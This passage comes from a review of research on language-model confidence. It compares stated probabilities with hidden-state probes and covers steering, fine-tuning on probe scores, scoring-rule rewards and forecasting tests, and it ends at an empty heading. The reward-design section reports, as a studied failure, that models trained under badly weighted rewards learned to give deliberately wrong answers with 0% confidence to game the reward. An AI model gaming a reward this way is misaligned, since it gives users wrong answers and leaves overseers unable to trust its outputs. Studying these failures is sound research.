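Each study so far meets some of these requirements. Kazei and Bulut control carefully for the question but don't compare probes with stated probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues have a question-only baseline and matched questions, but their probe predicts disagreement. Xi and colleagues come closest, with recalibration on the same labels, three new sets of factual questions and ten answers to each question. Their study mainly lacks a classifier fitted to the words of its 10,000 training questions, which would be easy to add.

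## Why does the stated number differ from what the hidden states encode?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. A model's hidden states may encode a good estimate of its accuracy that the stated number doesn't reflect, which some papers call a readout failure. The stated number may instead express how committed the model is to its answer, regardless of the evidence. Or the model may imitate how people write about confidence. Experiments that alter hidden states show that the number depends on an evaluation the model forms just after answering, so imitation alone doesn't explain it. It is less clear whether that evaluation reflects commitment or is a poor estimate of correctness.

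### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that readout failure explains the difference. They used three kinds of prompt with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B: one for only an answer, one for only the model's rating of its chance of solving the problem, and a joint prompt for both.

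They then fitted ridge probes (penalised weighted sums with no sigmoid) to hidden states at the end of the prompt. One probe predicted accuracy, measured as the share of 50 attempts that were right. The other predicted the confidence the model stated. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

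To compare the probes' weights, w and v, they used cosine similarity:

cos(w, v) = w·v / (|w| |v|).

The cosine similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that it fails to use its representation of accuracy when it states its confidence.

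However, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space this large. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017. A cosine below 0.04 means only that the two sets of weights are about as unrelated as random ones. Some of the difference between them may be noise, since two probes trained to predict the same target from different questions can also end up with quite different weights.

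Perpendicular weights don't make the probes' predictions unrelated, either. That depends on how the numbers in the hidden states vary together:

covariance of the two predictions = wᵀΣv,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that are almost always equal. If w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the cosine is 0, yet the two probes give almost the same prediction every time.

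Miao and Ungar ran further tests that deal with this problem better. They found ten directions in the hidden states that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted confidence, and tested the effect of removing each set. A confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance without the accuracy directions, and an accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the confidence directions. The two signals also appear to be only weakly related, since the highest correlation between any combinations of their leading directions was 0.40, and in most layers the highest was between 0.23 and 0.36.

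The probes' geometry is expected given the models' behaviour. If stated confidence tracks accuracy poorly, a probe that predicts confidence well and a probe that predicts accuracy well will tend to give weakly related predictions. The geometry confirms the gap between confidence and accuracy but doesn't explain how it arises.

### One prompt for solving and rating

Another method Miao and Ungar used gave directions far from perpendicular. They subtracted the average hidden state of low-confidence cases from that of high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two differences reached +0.26, at layer 21. Under the joint prompt, it fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that signs of effort on hard problems inflate the model's confidence.

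The two methods can disagree because a ridge fit adjusts each weight for overlap with the other numbers in the hidden state, while a difference between averages includes everything that tends to change along with confidence, such as the topic or length of the problem. Cosines between such differences can also be larger by chance. Just 200 directions accounted for over 96% of the variance in the hidden states, so even arbitrary groups of cases would tend to differ along the same few directions.

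Written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. Under the joint prompt, the model had to give its rating before its solution, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The two prompts also ended with different text, which by itself changes the hidden state at that point.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered and then stated its confidence. Its stated confidence became much more informative when they made it write a long chain of reasoning before answering, even on simple factual questions. A separate model that saw only the reasoning gave very similar confidence scores, so much of the information in a reasoning model's stated confidence may come from the visible text.

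### Steering the stated number

To test whether the confidence direction affects the model's stated confidence, Miao and Ungar added multiples of that direction to the hidden states while the model wrote its rating, a technique called steering. The table shows the average stated confidence on mathematics problems.

| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
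| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

Directions computed from mathematics problems also worked on other datasets, though the effect was small for Qwen2.5-7B. Directions from the base models also worked on their chat versions. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average stated probability was 11.4% at one extreme and 95.8% at the other.

Steering clearly changes the stated number, but the direction may have little to do with the model's own assessment. To obtain a wide range of ratings, the researchers added instructions to the prompt about how confident to be. One instruction was to assign confidence below 20 to most problems. A contrast between such prompts may mainly capture the instruction to state a high or low number. The intervention was also large. At a strength of 0.75, the added vector was three quarters as long as a typical hidden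 state. Miao and Ungar later used steering to correct stated confidence question by question, which requires only that steering change the number.

### Where the number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced the stated confidence to a particular place in the text. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence rating. The hidden state at the line break can't reflect the request, because the request comes later.

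Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating took effect at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break did not change the rating.

The researchers also swapped hidden states between questions. When they replaced the line-break state of a high-confidence case with that of a low-confidence case, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between cases with similar confidence did not have this effect, so the line-break state must carry information about confidence, not just about the particular answer.

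In another experiment, the researchers used a short prompt and blocked information from flowing between certain tokens. Blocking the last token's access to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its access to the line break after the answer changed the rating in about 21%. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer without being prompted to, store the result at the line break and retrieve it when it has to give a rating. The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

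The stored evaluation contains more than token probabilities. Hidden states at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. But the extra information didn't make the ratings more accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for predicting correctness, compared with 0.75 for its average token probability.

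### Commitment or correctness

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer again and chose either to submit it or to reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. Token probabilities predicted both outcomes about equally well.

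Kumaran points out that the stated number could predict whether a model withholds an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if the number were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer whose estimate falls below some threshold, the estimate predicts that decision perfectly but predicts correctness only as well as the evidence allows.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict, using the four models that don't reason before answering. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from token probabilities what they shared with stated confidence, they still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence has a component that reflects commitment and is separate from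 the evidence for the answer.

That component could also be ordinary error. Suppose a model's estimate of its accuracy equals the evidence plus a mistake specific to the question, and the model uses this estimate both to state a number and to decide whether to submit. Subtracting the evidence leaves the mistake, which predicts the decision but not correctness. This would produce the same results without a separate tendency to commit. Kumaran accepts that a poorly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

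In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold that answer, before the model had seen the prompt that offered the choice. The best such probe applied before the answer had an AUROC of only 0.68. Steering along the part of the confidence direction perpendicular to the token-probability direction also changed how often the model withheld its answers. This suggests that a common internal state influences both the stated number and the decision to withhold.

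The finding may not hold for small models. Ghosh and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models and found almost no relation between the stated number and whether the model answered or passed, though the stated numbers hardly varied.

### How much the hidden states add

Readout failure requires the hidden states to contain information about correctness that the model's output lacks. Kumaran found little such information in Gemma 4 31B. A probe for correctness on its hidden states had an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as a classifier that combined the model's two stated ratings with its token probabilities.

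*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the "hidden knowledge" that probes find to poorly calibrated output probabilities. Correcting those probabilities reduced the probes' advantage to between 0.008 and 0.076 AUROC. Much of the information missing from stated numbers may therefore be available from token probabilities, without a probe.

Stated confidence alone can still miss much of what the hidden states encode. Cacioli's main probe of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.805 on trivia, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities and 0.554 for stated confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes could detect when a model was reasoning from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence only separated plausible-looking answers from implausible ones.

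A probe trained to predict correctness may also detect the model's own judgement of the answer. Lu (2026) found in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* that such probes often ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this because the model's judgement is usually correct. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states represent an answer as wrong when the model says it is right.

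Even a real correctness signal may not affect confidence in the expected way. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), steering the hidden states of LLaDA-8B towards "correct" lowered the model's endorsement of its own answer and left accuracy unchanged. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. If a correctness signal had simply not reached the model's endorsement, strengthening that signal should have raised the endorsement or had no effect.

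### A circuit that raises stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They took questions that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly, and replaced the model's answer in the prompt with the right one before asking for a confidence rating. In some cases, this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. The researchers used those cases to trace which connections carried the preference.

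In Qwen2.5-3B, removing a circuit of 3,000 connections, out of about 528,000, eliminated 75% to 79% of the model's preference for stating high confidence numbers. Eight of the ten most important components on one dataset were also among the top ten on the other two. These components overlapped little with those the model used to retrieve facts.

The researchers then tried other replacements for the model's answer. For example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. They replaced this with the right answer, "politician", and with wrong answers such as "priest", which was plausible, and "board game", which was unrelated. Across the test cases, the right answer lowered the preference score by 8.5 points, plausible wrong answers by 7.7 and unrelated ones by 8.7. Confidence apparently fell because the answer was no longer the model's own. This fits the commitment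 explanation. However, the researchers had selected cases in which the right answer lowered confidence, so the test doesn't show that models generally ignore correctness.

Weakening the circuit improved calibration, mostly by reducing overconfidence generally. On a set of search-engine questions, about a fifth of which Qwen answered correctly, its ECE fell from 0.551 to 0.103. Its Brier score fell to 0.159, but always stating the overall success rate would have scored about 0.16. Ordinary recalibration with labelled answers reached an ECE of 0.016. The circuit seems to raise stated confidence in general more than it blocks information about correctness from reaching the stated number.

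Overconfidence also arises in token probabilities, before the model states a number. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) identified attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that promote confident errors on multiple-choice questions. Turning off a few of these heads improved the calibration of token probabilities while preserving accuracy. So a faulty step between the hidden state and the stated number can't explain all overconfidence.

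### Imitation of human writing

The oldest of the three explanations is that models imitate the way people state confidence in the training data. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, most stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, a pattern that also appears in text written by people. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that such scores reflect the language of the training data rather than real uncertainty.

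Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested this with models whose training data is public. For each stated confidence, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence. They estimated each text's influence by comparing two gradients, one describing how the model would have to change to make the training text more likely, and the other how it would have to change to make the stated confidence more likely.

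For OLMo2-13B, texts about the subject had more influence than generic texts about confidence 0.78 times as often as the reverse. Generic texts therefore had the greater influence more often, as the imitation explanation predicts. For OLMo2-7B, a smaller model from the same family, the ratio was 1.42.

It isn't clear that this ratio helps explain the stated number. When Xia and colleagues left the number out of the calculation, the ratios were 0.75 and 1.41, almost the same as before. They regard this as a sign that the method is robust, but a measure that barely changes without the number can't explain much about why the model chose 90% over 60%.

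Imitation of training text can explain why models favour round, high numbers. It less easily explains the swap experiments, in which inserting a hidden state from another question changed the rating while the text stayed the same. Models may learn from training text which numbers people use, and then choose among those numbers using an evaluation stored after the answer.

### Telling the explanations apart

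A direct test of the commitment explanation would change the penalty for a wrong answer before asking for the rating. The penalty doesn't affect the probability that a given answer is right, so the rating should stay the same if it estimates correctness, but fall as the penalty rises if it expresses readiness to commit. Kumaran varied the wording of the choice between submitting and withholding, but only after the models had stated their confidence.

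To test for readout failure, researchers could train one classifier to predict correctness from all the model's output signals and another to predict it from the same signals plus the hidden states, using the same labelled answers. Only better predictions from the second classifier would show that the hidden states contain information the output lacks. Researchers could then transfer just the part of the hidden state that predicts correctness from one answer to another. If the output lacks this information because the model doesn't use it, the transfer should leave the stated number unchanged. The test should include Lu's conflict cases, to separate correctness from the model's assessment of its answer.

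To test whether imitation explains the difference, researchers could train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how people express confidence. For example, they could replace most mentions of "90%" with "70%" in the texts for one copy. If imitation determines the numbers a model states, that copy should state lower numbers than the other, even on subjects that the altered texts never mention, but rank its answers in much the same order.

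## Can a model be trained to state what a probe reads?

A model can learn to state roughly what a probe reads, at least on factual questions. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on a probe's scores cut the ECE of its stated probabilities from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of question used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other factual questions. This doesn't show why the stated probabilities were poorly calibrated before fine-tuning, partly because training without a probe can bring similar gains.

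### Probe-guided self-distillation

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on its own answers after correcting the confidence stated in them, a method they call probe-guided self-distillation. They sampled 20 varied responses to each TriviaQA training question and scored each response with the probe. One question asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow, but in one response the model answered York and stated a confidence of 85. The probe gave that response about 66%. A script replaced 85 with 66 in the reasoning and the final line, and left the rest of the text, including the wrong answer, unchanged.

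Changing only the number can produce a response that contradicts itself, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. Xi and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B rate from 1 to 5 how well the wording fitted the new number. For each question, they kept the response rated 5 whose probe score was closest to the question's average. They then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these responses, with extra weight on the tokens of the final number, which produced a model that doesn't need a probe when it answers.

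In a variant, the researchers labelled every response with the question's average probe score over all 20 samples. They also trained a model on measured accuracy, the share of sampled answers that were right, and tested *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains the final number with a version of the Brier score and uses no probe. In the table, "other sets" means the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

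| Source of the probability | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original model, recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Trained on measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Trained on average probe scores | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
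| *ConfTuner* | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration did as well as training, but it did much worse on the other sets. The new labels account for nearly all of the improvement from training. When the researchers fine-tuned on responses with the original confidence left in, the ECE on the other sets stayed at 0.522. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points with or without the new labels, so better answers don't explain the better calibration.

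The trained model didn't quite match the probe, which had an average ECE of about 0.06 and an AUROC of about 0.81 on the other sets. But its probabilities became more consistent with each other. When the original model gave several different answers to one trivia question, its confidences in them added up to 229% on average, though at most one could be right. After training, the total averaged 138%.

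*ConfTuner* had the best Brier score and AUROC on the other sets, although Xi and colleagues ran it only once. Its weakness is that it trains only the final number, not any confidence stated in the reasoning. In 28.0% of responses that contained both, the two differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores. Typically, the model stated around 60% at the end of its reasoning and then gave 20% as its final number.

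### Why probe scores work better than measured accuracy

Xi and colleagues found that a model trained on measured accuracy had twice the ECE on new sets of questions as one trained on probe scores, even though measured accuracy was the more accurate label. Measured accuracy estimates the model's chance of success, so 6 correct answers in 20 attempts suggest a chance of about 30%. With ten samples per question, its root mean square error was 0.077, against 0.187 for the average probe score.

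Their explanation is that a model can learn only distinctions that its hidden states reflect. Suppose two questions about little-known footballers produce almost the same hidden state, but the model always gets one right and the other wrong. Labels based on measured accuracy would be 100% and 0%, while a probe would give both about 50%. To reproduce the 100% and 0% labels, the model has to memorise the two questions, which doesn't help it estimate its accuracy on a question about a third footballer.

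To test this, the researchers trained two models on hybrid targets. The first model's targets ranked the responses by measured accuracy but took their values from the probe, which are less extreme. Its ECE on the other sets was 0.233, no better than the 0.228 of a model trained on measured accuracy alone. The second model's targets kept the probe's ranking and took their values from measured accuracy, and its ECE was 0.145. The improvement on new questions therefore comes mainly from the probe's ranking.

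Most of that gain came from the 56% of test questions that the trained models almost never got right. On these, the average stated probability was 29% for the model trained on measured accuracy and 18% for the second hybrid. Models also reproduced their training labels more closely when the ranking came from the probe, as the explanation predicts. The explanation remains unproven because the researchers ran this test only on Qwen, and they trained the base version, while the probe had read hidden states from the finished reasoning model.

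A model trained to state what a probe reads also tends to miss the errors that the probe misses. On multiple-choice questions where the trained model usually chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, it was right 6% of the time but stated a 69% probability of being right.

### A failed attempt and its rescue

Cacioli preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence on trivia questions. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the target confidence ranged from 5% if no answers were right to 95% if all were. Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. Training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

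The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could fit its targets by stating 95% almost every time. Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with the same targets shuffled between questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain came from matching each target to its question, not from practice with the format.

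The rescued model still wasn't well calibrated. It stated either 5% or 95% on nearly every question, probably because 85% of the training questions had either zero or ten right answers. It was right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Its accuracy also stayed low, at 49.7%.

Cacioli's next paper, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), replaces these targets with a probe's scores, which take values across the whole range. It covers eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to rank answers, and the ranking carried over to other factual datasets. At 70 billion, training in two stages closed 66% of the gap, but only for a score computed from the token probabilities of the possible confidence numbers. The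 paper's ECE of 0.042 was measured after recalibration, so the results are better evidence about ranking than about whether the stated numbers are calibrated without adjustment.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* also reports swapping hidden states at the position where the model writes its confidence. The swaps could raise or lower the stated confidence and left 83% of answers unchanged, while swaps in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. Cacioli interprets this as a routing problem, which would support the readout-failure explanation. However, fine-tuning may create a connection between correctness and the stated number rather than repair one that the original model already had.

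### Steering the number without retraining

Miao and Ungar correct the model's stated confidence while the model is writing it, without changing the model's weights. The target for each question is their accuracy probe's estimate, recalibrated with isotonic regression. To reach it, they steer along the confidence direction described in the previous section. They first tried 41 steering strengths on separate validation questions and recorded the average confidence the model stated at each. If the target for a new question is 30%, they use these results to find the strength that produces 30% on average, and apply it.

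| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

These figures are for mathematics problems. Each compares the average of 50 stated confidences with the share of 50 separate attempts that were right. Averaging removes most of the random variation in single answers, so the figures look better than scores based on one answer at a time.

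The improvement is large, but it is weak evidence of what the model itself can express. The steering would produce 30% just as readily if the target came from a random number generator. In effect, the stated number is the probe's estimate with added noise. The main comparison doesn't include the probe's estimate on its own. The method also requires access to hidden states every time someone uses the model, plus a separate pass to generate the confidence.

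### Rewards that make honesty the best policy

A model can also be trained to state calibrated probabilities without a probe. The ordinary reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty based on a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best average score, as it does with the Brier score.

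To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the average penalty is smallest when q = p. This isn't true if the penalty is the absolute difference between q and the outcome. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, that penalty would average 0.42 if the model stated 70%, but only 0.30 if it stated 100%.

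The Brier penalty is not enough by itself, because the model also chooses the answer. An honest 70% costs 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% costs nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore keep the reward for being right. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

average reward = p² − (q − p)².

The best choice of q is still p, and the average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

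Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the scheme is safe only if the penalty's weight is no greater than 1. With a weight of 2, a model that gives an answer with a 30% chance of being right and honestly states 30% earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average. It does better by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%, which earns 0. A logarithmic penalty has this problem at any weight, because it has no upper limit. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with unsafe rewards could learn to do this on some questions in ordinary datasets.

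After removing some of the paragraphs, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, and accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one.

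They also fitted a linear probe to the model trained with the ordinary reward. Its ECE was 0.10 on the original task and 0.38 on the others, so the trained model's stated probabilities were better calibrated than the probe. But the probe was weak. It read the final layer, where signals of correctness are often poorer, and its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than that of stating 63% every time.

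### Why such rewards can fail

Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B without success. In the longest run, of 437 steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, although accuracy varied from 69% to 81%. They had done little tuning, but Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify a more general obstacle in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, and the three reasoning models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses.

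If π is the probability that the model states a particular value, u the average reward for that value and J the average reward over all values, the push towards or away from it is

π × (u − J).

Reinforcement learning barely reinforces a confidence value that the model states only once in 1,000 responses, even if that value would earn a high reward. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, the ECE fell but the AUROC didn't rise. The model had shifted between a few high confidence values without learning to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

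To fix this, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100% if the response is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, they label right responses 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the average across all responses is still 40%. The researchers use equal numbers of responses for each target. They train the stated confidence on all responses, but the reasoning and answers only on correct ones. This avoids the problem that Cacioli's filter was meant to solve without discarding low-confidence examples. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and ranking for all five reward methods they tested.

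### Transfer and closed models

None of these methods reliably produces calibrated numbers on unfamiliar tasks. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which uses a logarithmic reward, reports better calibration on unseen tasks, but that calibration may still be poor. The ECE of Damani and colleagues' model was seven times higher on other tasks than on the training task, and that of Xi and colleagues' model was nearly five times higher even though the other question sets were also factual. On SimpleQA, where Xi and colleagues' model got under 8% of the questions right, always stating 0% would have given a lower ECE.

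The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones seems to transfer better. On MATH-500, Xi and colleagues' trivia-trained model had an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.718 for a model trained the same way without the probe's labels. The trivia-trained model also had a low ECE of 0.053, but again largely because the test was easy, as it got 90% of the problems right. The researchers claim calibration only for factual questions.

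The other limit is that someone has to read a model's hidden states to create the probe scores it trains on, although the trained model can run behind an ordinary chat interface. Developers of closed models such as GPT-6.2 or Claude could create this data, but outsiders can only recalibrate the stated numbers, sample several answers to the same question or, where the developer offers fine-tuning, train on measured accuracy. All of these methods also need answers that someone can mark as right or wrong, which rules out most long-form writing.

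## How do stated and probed probabilities compare on forecasts of real events?

Sarfati and colleagues found that probes were better calibrated than the models' stated probabilities in all five of their forecasting tests, with an ECE 21% to 81% lower. The probes did not always rank forecasts better, and for a model trained to forecast, the two methods had almost the same AUROC. The researchers compared the probes with raw stated probabilities, so the probe's access to labelled forecasts could explain some or all of its calibration advantage for that model.

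### Questions that have no answer yet

Quiz questions have settled answers, but nobody knows yet who will win next month's election. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) argue that absolute certainty is a fault in a forecast even if the prediction comes true. More reading could reduce the part of a forecaster's uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not the part that comes from events that haven't happened yet.

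Chance in the outcomes limits the scores that even a perfect forecaster can get. Suppose the home team has a 70% chance of winning each of 50 matches and a 30% chance in each of 50 others. A forecaster who states these probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but gets a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.70, because the home team loses about 15 of the first 50 matches and wins about 15 of the others. An AUROC of 0.76 would be well below what Xi and colleagues' probe achieved on trivia, but it could be close to the limit on some forecasting questions.

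Evaluators have to wait for the outcomes of real events. Yuan and colleagues instead score a model's confidence against a target computed from human forecasts, so their score measures agreement with the forecasters rather than calibration. For yes-or-no questions, their formula never sets the target above 73%, even if the forecasters were certain and right.

### A model trained to forecast

Sarfati and colleagues work at Eternis, which makes forecasting models, and Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks, so both companies have an interest in the results. They tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Eternis developed from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. The model answers open-ended questions, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing on a terrorism charge, usually with five news articles as context. It is told to give a short answer and the probability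 that the answer is correct, and that a version of the Brier score will determine its reward.

The model was right about 37% of the time, but its stated probability averaged 50%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model pick less likely tokens more often, reduced agreement among its answers from 66% to 30%, but its average stated probability stayed near 50%.

The main test used 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions. The probe used covariance pooling at layer 21 of 36, over the text up to the end of the model's reasoning. The table also includes results for two sets of questions that differ in theme and format from the training questions, and for two general-purpose models.

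| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports news | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera news | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

In the main test, the stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% and overconfident above it. Forecasts stated at 75% were right 44% of the time, and those stated at 93% were right 70% of the time. The stated probabilities were still informative, with a better Brier score (0.190) than always stating 37% would get (about 0.23).

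The AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities. Adjusting the stated probabilities with a simple curve that lowered 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% might therefore have done as well as the probe, without using hidden states. The ECEs are less certain than they would be with 3,020 independent forecasts, because the ten forecasts for each question are closely related.

The probe still did better on the two news sources, but by a smaller margin. On Al Jazeera questions, its probabilities were still off by 14 percentage points on average. The model's stated probabilities were hardly useful there, even for ranking (AUROC 0.587).

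### Models without forecasting training

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on 11,835 forecasts for each of the two GLM models, which come from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On 2,960 test forecasts, the probe for GLM-4.7-Flash had an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.669 for the model's stated probabilities. For GLM-4.5-Air, the figures were 0.783 and 0.691.

Recalibration couldn't have produced these gains in ranking, but only GLM-4.5-Air's gain clearly remained after the leakage checks described earlier. On the 1,747 forecasts left, the probe led by 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149).

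Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, and reasoning length did not explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions would be another useful check.

### The named answer and the event

These probes estimate the probability that the model's answer will prove right, but a user may need the probability of a different outcome. If a model predicts that candidate A will win an election and the probe assigns that answer 60%, candidate B's chance could be anything from 0% to 40%, depending on the other candidates. If the model names B in another response, the probe estimates that answer's probability separately, so the probabilities for all the candidates may not add up to 100%.

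The studies below by Dai et al., Turtel et al. and Tao et al. use yes-or-no questions, and their models state the probability that the event will happen, so their ECEs are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

### Confidence before reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much a forecast changes while the model reasons. They made a larger version, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning section. On 67% of the main test questions, this answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning freely. The two answers matched on 64% and 56% of the questions in two Al Jazeera sets.

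The model's average stated probability for each question was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test and 0.87 and 0.78 on the Al Jazeera sets. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer in 4% of cases and to the same wrong answer in 72%.

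For this model, then, the prompt largely determines both the answer and the confidence. Other models may behave differently. Podolak and Verma found that long reasoning made DeepSeek R1-32B's stated confidence much more informative. The correlations also use averages over ten responses, so they don't show whether reasoning changes the model's confidence in an individual forecast.

A probe on the 8B model had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, where it can only distinguish one question from another. The later probe's AUROC was no higher, which suggests that it also mostly identifies which questions the model tends to get right.

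The researchers measured how widely the 32B model's probability was spread over different answers before it reasoned, and split the questions into three equal groups by that spread. After reasoning, the model was right 56% of the time in the group with the least spread, 39% in the middle group and 13% in the group with the most. The researchers then trained a classifier on this and similar signals to decide when the model could skip its reasoning. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% and kept accuracy within about one percentage point of full reasoning.

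### Evidence that the reasoning omits

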